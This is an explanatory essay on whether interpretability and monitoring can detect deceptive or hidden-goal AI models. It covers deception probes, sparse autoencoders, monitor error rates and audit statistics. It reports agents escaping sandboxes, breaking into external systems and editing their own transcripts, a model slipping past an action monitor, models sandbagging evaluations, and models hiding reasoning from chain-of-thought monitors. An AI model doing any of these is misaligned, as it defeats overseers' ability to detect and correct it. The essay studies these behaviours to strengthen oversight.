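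When dangerous conversations are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, it will flag 9 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Acting on every flag would mostly block innocent users, so flagged conversations need a second check. Anthropic's search for break-ins used two stages like this, with a low-compute filter that passed about 2% of transcripts to a more careful reviewer.

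A monitor used this way can raise many false alarms and still be useful. Missed cases are a bigger problem, because the second reviewer never sees them. A company can measure how often the monitor misses planted examples, but those may be easier to catch than real ones. If the company keeps the activation monitor as a secondary layer, behind restrictions on what the model can access, it doesn't have to rely heavily on the absence of an alarm.

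### METR's review of the risk report

An argument that a model is safe enough to use is the clearest test of how much weight internal evidence carries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes that argument for the company's models, in eight claims about the danger from misalignment. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report supports this claim with experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how the current models were trained and Anthropic's alignment assessment. That assessment can include internal readings alongside behavioural tests.

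The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Internal readings have been most useful on this question, and they have made it harder to argue that the models are safe. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are reasons to trust good behaviour during tests less, without providing an equally strong new reason for confidence.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"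 and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This suggests that the conclusion that the models are safe depended little on internal evidence. If they are safe mainly because they couldn't do enough damage, that conclusion would largely hold even if every NLA explanation in the audits were wrong. It would also become less secure as capabilities improve, whatever the internal readings showed. METR's verdict covers Anthropic's evidence as a whole, not interpretability specifically, so it doesn't show that the readings were inaccurate.

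Jurkovic and colleagues also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. Their assessment supports Lindsey's caution about relying on monitors, although Anthropic's monitoring includes much more than tools that read activations.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during that process.

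They were therefore judging Anthropic's account of its models without examining the activations. Outsiders have had more ways to check capabilities. METR (2026) could draw on its own estimate of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 can complete, and on early results from unreleased evaluations, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the model in March. To check an NLA reading in the same way, a reviewer would need the model's activations and a trained NLA, or enough access to have Anthropic run new tests on request. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

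## What changes as models grow

As models become more capable, METR's main reason for calling the risk low gets weaker, and internal readings would have to improve at least as fast to compensate. Improving them gets harder as models grow, because a larger model represents more concepts, uses more neurons on each token, works through longer tasks, and solves harder problems without writing down its steps. But some of a model's units may become easier to read with size, and AI agents can now do much of the reading.

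### Rare concepts need very large dictionaries

SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues estimated how rare a concept has to be for this to happen in Claude 3 Sonnet. They searched their SAEs for latents representing particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked how often each one appeared in the training data. An SAE had about an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was roughly one divided by the number of active latents, meaning those that ever became active. Their largest SAE had about 12 million active latents out of 34 million, so its threshold was about one token in 12 million.

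By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs roughly a billion working latents. Some familiar concepts also fall below the threshold. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved predictably as they added latents, but larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. More latents wouldn't be enough without more text, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would come up only about 40 times in 40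 billion.

The dictionaries that outside researchers can use are much smaller. Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page, which covers Google's open model of that name, lists Gemma Scope 2 as a December 2025 collection of SAEs and transcoders. One dictionary in the collection, for the chat version of the model, has 262,000 latents, and people can browse it on Neuronpedia. If Templeton and colleagues' rule holds for a different model and SAE design, and every latent works, that dictionary will probably lack concepts that appear less than about once in 262,000 tokens.

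Adding latents doesn't improve every kind of coverage. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looks at transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and measures the share of the layer's neurons that have a latent writing in nearly the same direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this share stopped rising by 256,000 latents, though the largest dictionary had a million. The result held however strict a match the researchers required. The extra latents may still have captured rarer concepts or divided up common ones, but they didn't recover more of the layer's neurons.

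### More neurons on each token, but a smaller share

Even with a complete dictionary, we would not know how much of it someone has to consult to explain a single prediction. inneratom-ai measured this for neurons in 23 open models, using Tigges and colleagues' test and allowing the same 2.9% rise in average loss.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number it had to keep still rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

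The same thing happened in the other three families of dense models (models without separate experts). The families cover very different ranges of size, so the right-hand column shows each rise per tenfold increase in nominal size.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
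| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.8× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |

Size clearly isn't all that matters. The 2-billion-parameter Granite needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

The falling share helps anyone who wants to know which parts of a network they can ignore on a given token. Some of the decline may occur simply because large models can contain neurons that do nothing. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some layers of OPT-66B, an older model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

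As the number of neurons rises, a full account of the prediction takes longer to read. At one neuron description per second, 14,000 would take about four hours and 286,000 would take 79 hours, for one token. Part of the rise in neurons may come from the test. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase in loss is a smaller absolute amount. If the loss is 3 in a small model and 2 in a large one, the allowed increases are 0.087 and 0.058, and the large model has to keep more neurons to stay within the stricter limit.

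These counts are also far above the 200 or so neurons that were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama. That circuit only had to preserve a preference between two verb forms, whereas inneratom-ai's neurons had to preserve nearly everything about the prediction on ordinary text. A small circuit could therefore still account for a narrow behavior in a very large model, but inneratom-ai's study doesn't measure whether such circuits also grow with model size.

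### Whether the units get cleaner

If each neuron became easier to understand as models grew, that would partly make up for there being more of them. Cammarata says his findings hold in models with trillions of parameters. But Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that one group of neurons gets cleaner as models grow while making up less and less of the network.

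Rosetta neurons are neurons that recur in models that different groups have trained separately. To find them, researchers ran two language models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted a pair if each neuron was the other's closest match. The models came from four families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters.

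The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the growth does not come merely from larger networks having more chances for a coincidental match.

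Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew. Dravid and colleagues compared the direction each neuron writes in with the direction for every token, and measured how strongly the neuron concentrated on a few tokens. In the Pythia models, average concentration rose with size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the pictures that most activated each neuron and asked whether the responses shared a single visual feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest.

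They explain this with a simple model of competition for space. Rank the features from most to least useful, and let the usefulness of the feature at rank r be proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature gets an isolation score s, which compares how much of a neuron's activity comes from that feature with how much comes from others. The network has a total budget for isolation that grows with its number of neurons, and making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. The best way to spend the budget is

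s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for everything below it.

With β = 2, the budget is (r₀ − 1)², so the cutoff is rank 11 for a budget of 100 and rank 21 for a budget of 400. A network four times as large therefore isolates about twice as many features. The features that the smaller network also isolates become much cleaner, with the score of the feature at rank 5 rising from 3.8 to 16.6. These results match both trends. But the model assumes that networks are in superposition and always have more features than neurons, so its fit can't settle the dispute with Cammarata over that assumption.

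The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem, because a neuron can be readable without having a counterpart in another model. Suppose a small network has one neuron for cars, while one larger network has a neuron for each make and another has one for each viewing angle. The neurons in the larger networks would all be easy to describe, but few would match between them. The selectivity score could also miss readable neurons, since one that responds to plural subjects might slightly affect many tokens. The image results are harder to reconcile with Cammarata's, because GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron had one visual theme and found fewer such neurons outside the Rosetta group as the models grew. Cammarata's image models had a different architecture, and he judged the neurons himself.

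Rosetta neurons can be very precise. Dravid and colleagues used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A non-Rosetta neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for choosing at random. Both neurons were hand-picked, though, and JavaScript is much more sharply defined than deception.

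### Agent runs with thousands of steps

Better units don't help much if there is too much activity to read. An attribution graph explains one next token, and an NLA explains one activation. An AI agent may produce a hundred thousand tokens or more on a task, and the important decision may be spread over many of them. Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

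In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. It couldn't rule out that it had missed better alterations.

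METR also had no way to query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. The words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. Henry concludes that nobody showed the model to be unreadable, because nobody tried to read it, as far as the reports show.

But the incident only partly supports the case for reading a model's internals. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running. The altered transcripts are a better reason to record activations, since editing a text file doesn't change a separate record of what the network computed.

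An investigator with that record would still have to decide where to look. Suppose a run has 100,000 tokens and the crucial passage takes up 100 of them. If the investigator runs an NLA on random tokens, they need about 3,000 explanations for a 95% chance that at least one comes from the passage. At 100 tokens per explanation, that is 300,000 tokens to read, three times the length of the run. Choosing the tokens by reading the transcript first would take less work, but the explanations would then mostly cover moments that already looked suspicious in the text.

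In June 2026, Anthropic described an attempt to reduce the number of SAE latent activations people have to read. An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of active latents for every token. With 50 active per token, a 1,000-token reply gives 50,000 activations to read, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. This gives 50 active latents for the whole reply.

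One experiment compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a turn-averaged one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model incorrectly answered 95. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits, while the most active latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The improvement held up on turns 150 times longer than the average turn in training.

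Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of SAE. Given a turn's latents, it identified the matching turn among ten candidates 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the ordinary one, whose latents often reveal specific phrases. When asked which latents described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. It was comparing summaries, so this preference doesn't show that the turn-averaged latents had more influence on the answer.

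Averaging works best for states that persist throughout a turn, such as distress or a suspicion of being tested, and could easily miss brief ones. A direction that is active at strength 10 on one token in 1,000 adds only 0.01 to the average. Averaging also loses the order of events. If an agent recognizes that a server belongs to a real company and decides two tokens later to carry on, the turn-averaged latents won't show which came first. Even after averaging, a run of 300 turns would have 15,000 active latents, so someone would have to summarize the averages too.

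### Reasoning that models don't write down

Most monitoring still relies on text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. A transformer does a limited amount of computation before each token, so for a long problem it has traditionally had to write down intermediate steps and read them back. If a model can do more of those steps without writing them down, this kind of monitor has less of its reasoning to review.

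*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026): without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

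Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

In another test, models had to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused about as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of runs there. 凤凰网 reports that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

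OpenAI has found a likely reason for the trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can do more without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. The researchers also find that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. They call both measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get larger.

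draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and adds that architecture matters too. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times. This lets it take more steps before it has to write anything. It would also complicate interpretability, because one neuron would then have several activations for the same token, and they might belong to different stages of the work.

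OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey cites this as a further reason to want monitors that read activations. But a greater need for these monitors doesn't make their readings more accurate. The readings may even become harder to check as reasoning becomes harder to monitor, because a model's written reasoning is one of the few things researchers can compare an NLA's output with, as they did for Opus 4.6.

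Longer unwritten reasoning also gives a tool more chances to make mistakes. If a tool reads each intermediate step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read all ten steps of a ten-step argument correctly only about 35% of the time.

However, larger models may hold intermediate concepts in a form that is easier to read. Swapping an unstated concept with the J-lens worked more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the lens did badly on GPT-2. But those experiments used questions with one unstated step, and a problem that takes a student 40 minutes has many more.

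### Agents that do the reading

If models are too large for people to read, AI agents could read them instead. Agents already write most labels for latents, and Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons before describing them. The agents' descriptions were most precise for strong activations, which on average are the ones the model depends on most.

An agent can get through a lot of work. For Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, an automated process strengthened each of the model's 442,368 neurons in turn, then pushed each one in the opposite direction, and asked the model "Who are you?" every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted and described all 884,736 final replies. In 34,220 of them, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed.

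Agents may be able to keep up with labeling neurons, since 36 times as many neurons need 36 times as many labels. They will find it harder to keep up with how neurons interact, because the same increase gives about 1,300 times as many pairs, and a plan or a deception could easily involve more than two neurons. Agents therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and their findings will depend on how well they choose.

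### Who checks the agents

Nobody has checked Claude Haiku's labels in the persona library, according to the library's notes on its method. Checking every label at ten seconds each would take a person about 2,500 hours, but checking a random sample of 400 would take little more than an hour and give the error rate to within about 5 percentage points. So there's no good reason to leave the average quality of automated labels unknown. However, a sample of 400 would probably miss serious errors that occur in only one label in 10,000.

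The labels also depend on the experiment that produced the replies. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the same prompts ran in a different batch. The clearest personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in every rerun. A human could tell from the stored replies whether Haiku had labeled them correctly, but not whether pushing the neuron again would produce the same reply, or what the neuron does when it isn't pushed.

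A second language model helps check labels only if it makes different mistakes from the first. On Neuronpedia, a Google model and an OpenAI model both labeled one latent in the large Gemma dictionary as concerning the public availability of AI models. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both labels could be wrong in the same way if the passages shown to the two models left out the latent's weaker activations, as top-activating passages do.

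Agents can also run the whole study. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes six experiments on the J-lens that Anthropic's model Fable helped design, ran almost autonomously, and wrote up. Elie isn't an expert in the field and warns that the design probably won't make complete sense to one. According to the page, every number was re-derived from the saved results. This check guards against invented figures, but it can't reveal a missing control or a measurement that doesn't answer the question. Elie also reads most papers through an agent and offers readers a prompt to do the same, so a result like this could go from design to reader without any expert looking at it.

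The most useful checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of a label. An agent can commit to a prediction about what removing a neuron will do, then remove it and compare the model's output with the prediction. The prediction has to come first. An agent that tries 100 useless descriptions against a test with a 5% chance of a false pass will get about five passes, and it can report those in good faith. People can also include random directions, untrained networks and models with planted flaws in the agent's workload without identifying them. If the agent finds a convincing meaning in a random direction, its other findings deserve less trust.

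These checks take little effort compared with the work they check, and people could run them without understanding the whole model. They work best for claims with a measurable consequence, such as the claim that suppressing a neuron will change "Austin" to "Texas". When an agent reports that a model broke into a server because it believed the server was simulated, there is no planted answer to compare the report with, and an expert still has to work out which experiment would show that the agent is wrong.

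## Whether a clean reading can show that nothing is wrong

An auditor can show that a model has a hidden goal with one finding that stands up to checking, but to show that it has none, the auditor has to know that the method would have found one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to build a case about one incident, and calls its aim "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

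An alarm is convincing if the method rarely raises false ones, which researchers can measure on the huge number of ordinary conversations they have. For a clean result to be convincing, the method must rarely miss a real problem. Measuring that requires models known to be hiding something, and so far researchers mostly have ones they made that way themselves.

### Nanda's argument

Many people in AI safety have argued that only interpretability can settle whether an advanced model is deceptive. A capable deceiver could say whatever its testers want to hear, but it would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who once believed this, calls the argument an isolated demand for rigour, because its proponents hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and assume that internal methods would meet it.

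Nanda argues from the premise that interpretability tools miss things. For example, SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and a feature may be spread over many neurons. Researchers also have no true answers to compare their explanations with, so they rely on proxies and can't tell how much they have understood. Nanda guesses that an important ability like deception would be in the part of a model that researchers can understand, not in its long tail of messy heuristics, but he isn't sure. He thinks researchers can probably extend their methods to larger models, though only with a lot of help from language models, which also make mistakes. Training pressure can also make internal signals less informative.

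Nanda's remaining premise is that it is extremely hard to prove a negative. If someone finds no mechanism for deception, they may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. He is fairly optimistic that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, but he thinks a failure to find any "tells us little".

Nanda concludes that neither internal nor behavioural methods will protect people with high reliability from AI far more capable than humans. (He tentatively suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as the standard for high reliability.) Interpretability should therefore be one layer of defence among several. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

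### How much a clean result changes the odds

How much a clean result tells us depends on how often the method catches real problems. Suppose auditors think a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and their method catches half of such goals and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden goal, and the method would miss 50 of them. Those 50 and the 900 models without a hidden goal would all get a clean result, so about 5.3% of the models with a clean result would still have a hidden goal.

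If the method would catch 95% of hidden goals, only 5 of 905 cleared models would have one, or about 0.55%. In general, if p is the chance beforehand and c is the catch rate,

chance after a clean result = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The auditors see the same clean result in both cases. The catch rate alone determines whether that result roughly halves the chance or divides it by 18, and the auditors have measured that rate only on planted goals.

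Suppose the method catches 95% of planted goals. The auditors think there is an 80% chance that it works as well on goals that arise in ordinary training, and a 20% chance that it catches none of them. Their overall catch rate is then 76%, and a clean result leaves a 2.6% chance of a hidden goal. Even if the method caught every planted goal, that chance would fall only to 2.2%. The auditors would therefore learn more from evidence that planted goals resemble real ones than from a higher catch rate on planted goals.

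Monitoring individual transcripts is also difficult because the behavior being monitored is rare, a problem that also affects the monitors Anthropic runs in production. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 1% of its alerts are correct. The chance that a transcript is deceptive is already low before the check, at 1 in 10,000, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 198,000.

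Many clean transcripts don't prove that a model never deceives people, because the detector's misses may not be random. If the detector misses 5% of deceptive transcripts at random, it would almost certainly flag a model that deceived people in ten transcripts. But the missed 5% might all be one kind of deception that the detector can't recognize, and a model that deceived people only in that way could produce a million transcripts without being flagged.

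### What deception probes catch

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published the best-known deception probes in 2025. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using contrasting examples of honesty and deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of the tests of these probes. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in the other, a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

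The Apollo team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the catch rate to 73.2%. If the first calculation used these figures as catch rates for hidden goals, the chance of a hidden goal after a clean result would be 0.4% at the 96% rate and 2.9% at the 73.2% rate.

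A probe can also do well on a test by detecting something that merely tends to accompany lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked eight earlier probes for this. In one test, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer broke this instruction by appearing in round brackets, while a wrong answer appeared in square brackets as instructed. All but one of the probes did worse than guessing on Llama 3.3 70B. One of Apollo's probes scored 0.17, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

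These probes had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of honesty. This is a serious weakness in a search for hidden goals, because a model trained to conceal something may look obedient when it does so. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which following the instructions meant saying something false, and this probe passed all three of their tests for misleading cues. But an earlier probe, used on another model, also did nearly perfectly on those tests, then scored 0.171 when the model was playing a character with false beliefs. There are probably other misleading cues that nobody has identified.

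Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. For detectors that used activations or the probabilities of answers, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Testing only on prompted lies would have made the detectors look much more promising, because across 31 models they got better at catching such lies as the models became more capable.

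Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported far better results with hidden goals. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of which either contradicted something earlier in the same text or avoided doing so. Their most flexible probe was a small transformer that read activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on two models that gave the same denial of a goal that only one of them had, so nobody could tell from the visible text which was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

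This is the best evidence so far that an internal reading can expose a lie that behaviour doesn't reveal. At those rates, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a hidden goal to about 0.7%, if the probe worked as well on real goals as it did on the planted goals in the test. An auditor who wanted to repeat the test would have to think of the right goal to ask about. The probe is also designed to detect statements that the model believes are false, so a model could mislead people with true statements without setting it off.

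Results also vary between planted cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used probes to look for models that were underperforming on purpose. The probes clearly indicated deception in one such model, Cedar. In another, Oak, the probes indicated no more deception when the model was underperforming than when it had been given the password that restored its abilities.

Even within one set of cases, a probe with a good overall score can miss most of the deception. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for false reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. They replayed the agents' transcripts through a separate open model and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it would rank a random deceptive run above a random honest one about 98% of the time. But with a threshold that flagged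 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and all of them with one that flagged 5%.

Those false-alarm rates are per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 5% rate would flag about 56% of honest runs of that length. The threshold that catches everything would therefore be little use as an alarm.

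### Why the test cases are hard to trust

All these catch rates depend on correctly labelled test cases. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers have enough reliable examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

Much deception is unplanned, as when a stick insect fools predators. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond that way to the name. A detector could catch every learned response of this kind and still miss planned deception, or it could catch planned deception and miss these responses.

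Role-play also makes labelling harder. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its "ramrod straight" posture, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the person writing such prompts probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher.

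A prompt can even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case Gemini was mistaken rather than lying.

Planting a belief through training doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is itself a form of lie detection. So a red team can only use lies that someone can detect in at least some setting, and a catch rate measured on those lies may overstate how well detectors would catch lies that no current method can reveal. Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs from the models' written reasoning, which partly explains why a language model that read this reasoning got the best score of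 any detector, 0.82.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic deception, though they don't claim the detectors will fail. New models make the problem harder because, as Wiblin suggested to Nanda, deception may look different in them than it did in the models researchers have already studied. In the discussion under his essay, Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

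### Several imperfect methods

An unreliable method can still be valuable when combined with others. Suppose two methods each catch half of hidden goals and their misses are independent. Together they miss a quarter. If the chance of a hidden goal starts at 10%, clean results from both methods lower it to 2.7%. Clean results from five such methods lower it to about 0.35%, which is further than a clean result from one method that catches 95% of hidden goals would lower it.

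The misses won't be fully independent, though. If every method misses the same 10% of hidden goals, the chance of a hidden goal can't fall below about 1.1%, however many clean results the auditors collect. Methods can easily share blind spots. For example, a probe trained on labels taken from written reasoning may miss the same cases as a monitor that reads the reasoning. And if a model pursues its goal only after a certain trigger, a behavioural test and an internal reading may both miss the goal when the trigger never appears.

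Auditors can estimate the overlap by counting the cases that both methods miss. If each method misses 10 of 50 planted goals and their misses are independent, both should miss about 2 of the same goals. If both miss the same 9, the second method catches only one goal that the first missed. Auditors can't work out this overlap from overall scores. In one set of simulated tasks in which agents pursued hidden side goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. A company might gain more from running both than from choosing the better one, but only if they miss different cases.

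Like a clean internal reading, a clean behavioural test can't prove that nothing is wrong. Amodei notes that people can discover jailbreaks only empirically, so a failed search doesn't rule one out. A commenter on Nanda's essay added that tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers, which is the problem Arvan raised with his two rules. It would therefore be inconsistent to dismiss a clean internal reading because it isn't proof and then accept a clean behavioural test.

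### What would justify a stronger claim

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be a useful part of an audit. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". In June 2026, the researchers considered the strong hope well out of reach. The results from *Telling FIBS* make it seem more achievable, at least for goals that an auditor can name.

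How reliable a method must be to support a claim that a model has no hidden goal depends on how likely the auditors thought one was before the test. These examples assume that the method gives no false alarms and finds nothing. If the auditors start with a 10% chance of a hidden goal, they are already 90% confident that there is none, and the method needs to catch only 53% of hidden goals to make them 95% confident. If they start at 50%, it needs to catch about 95% to give them the same confidence. To lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.1%, it would have to catch about 99.1%.

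Auditors would also need enough test cases to know the catch rate. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least 95% of hidden goals, they would need to test it on about 59 independent cases without a miss. For 99.1%, they would need about 330. Cooney and colleagues' 13 models, which came from seven designs, were a substantial project. Even a detector that identified all 13 could have a true catch rate of only 79%.

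Hundreds of similar cases wouldn't be enough either. The cases would have to include kinds of deception that the detector's developers hadn't seen, ideally created by a separate red team. They should also include deception that arose without anyone planting it. Agents may make such deception easier to study, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says, giving researchers evidence of a lie that doesn't depend on the detector.

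A clean reading would also be stronger evidence if there were a reason why deception had to appear in whatever the detector reads. Smith and colleagues think this is mostly true of written reasoning today, because models struggle to carry out complicated deceptive plans without writing them down. It becomes less true as models do more without written steps.

Nobody has a comparable argument for activations. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found about 20 linear directions that encode deception in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these may reflect accidental patterns in the examples, but a monitor that checks one direction can't rule out deception that shows up only in another.

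In the discussion of Nanda's essay, a commenter proposed a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter replied that explanations had so far accounted for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda added that a part that researchers think they understand can still carry hidden information, for instance in the exact strengths of an SAE's latents. He agreed that the idea could help if someone solved these problems.

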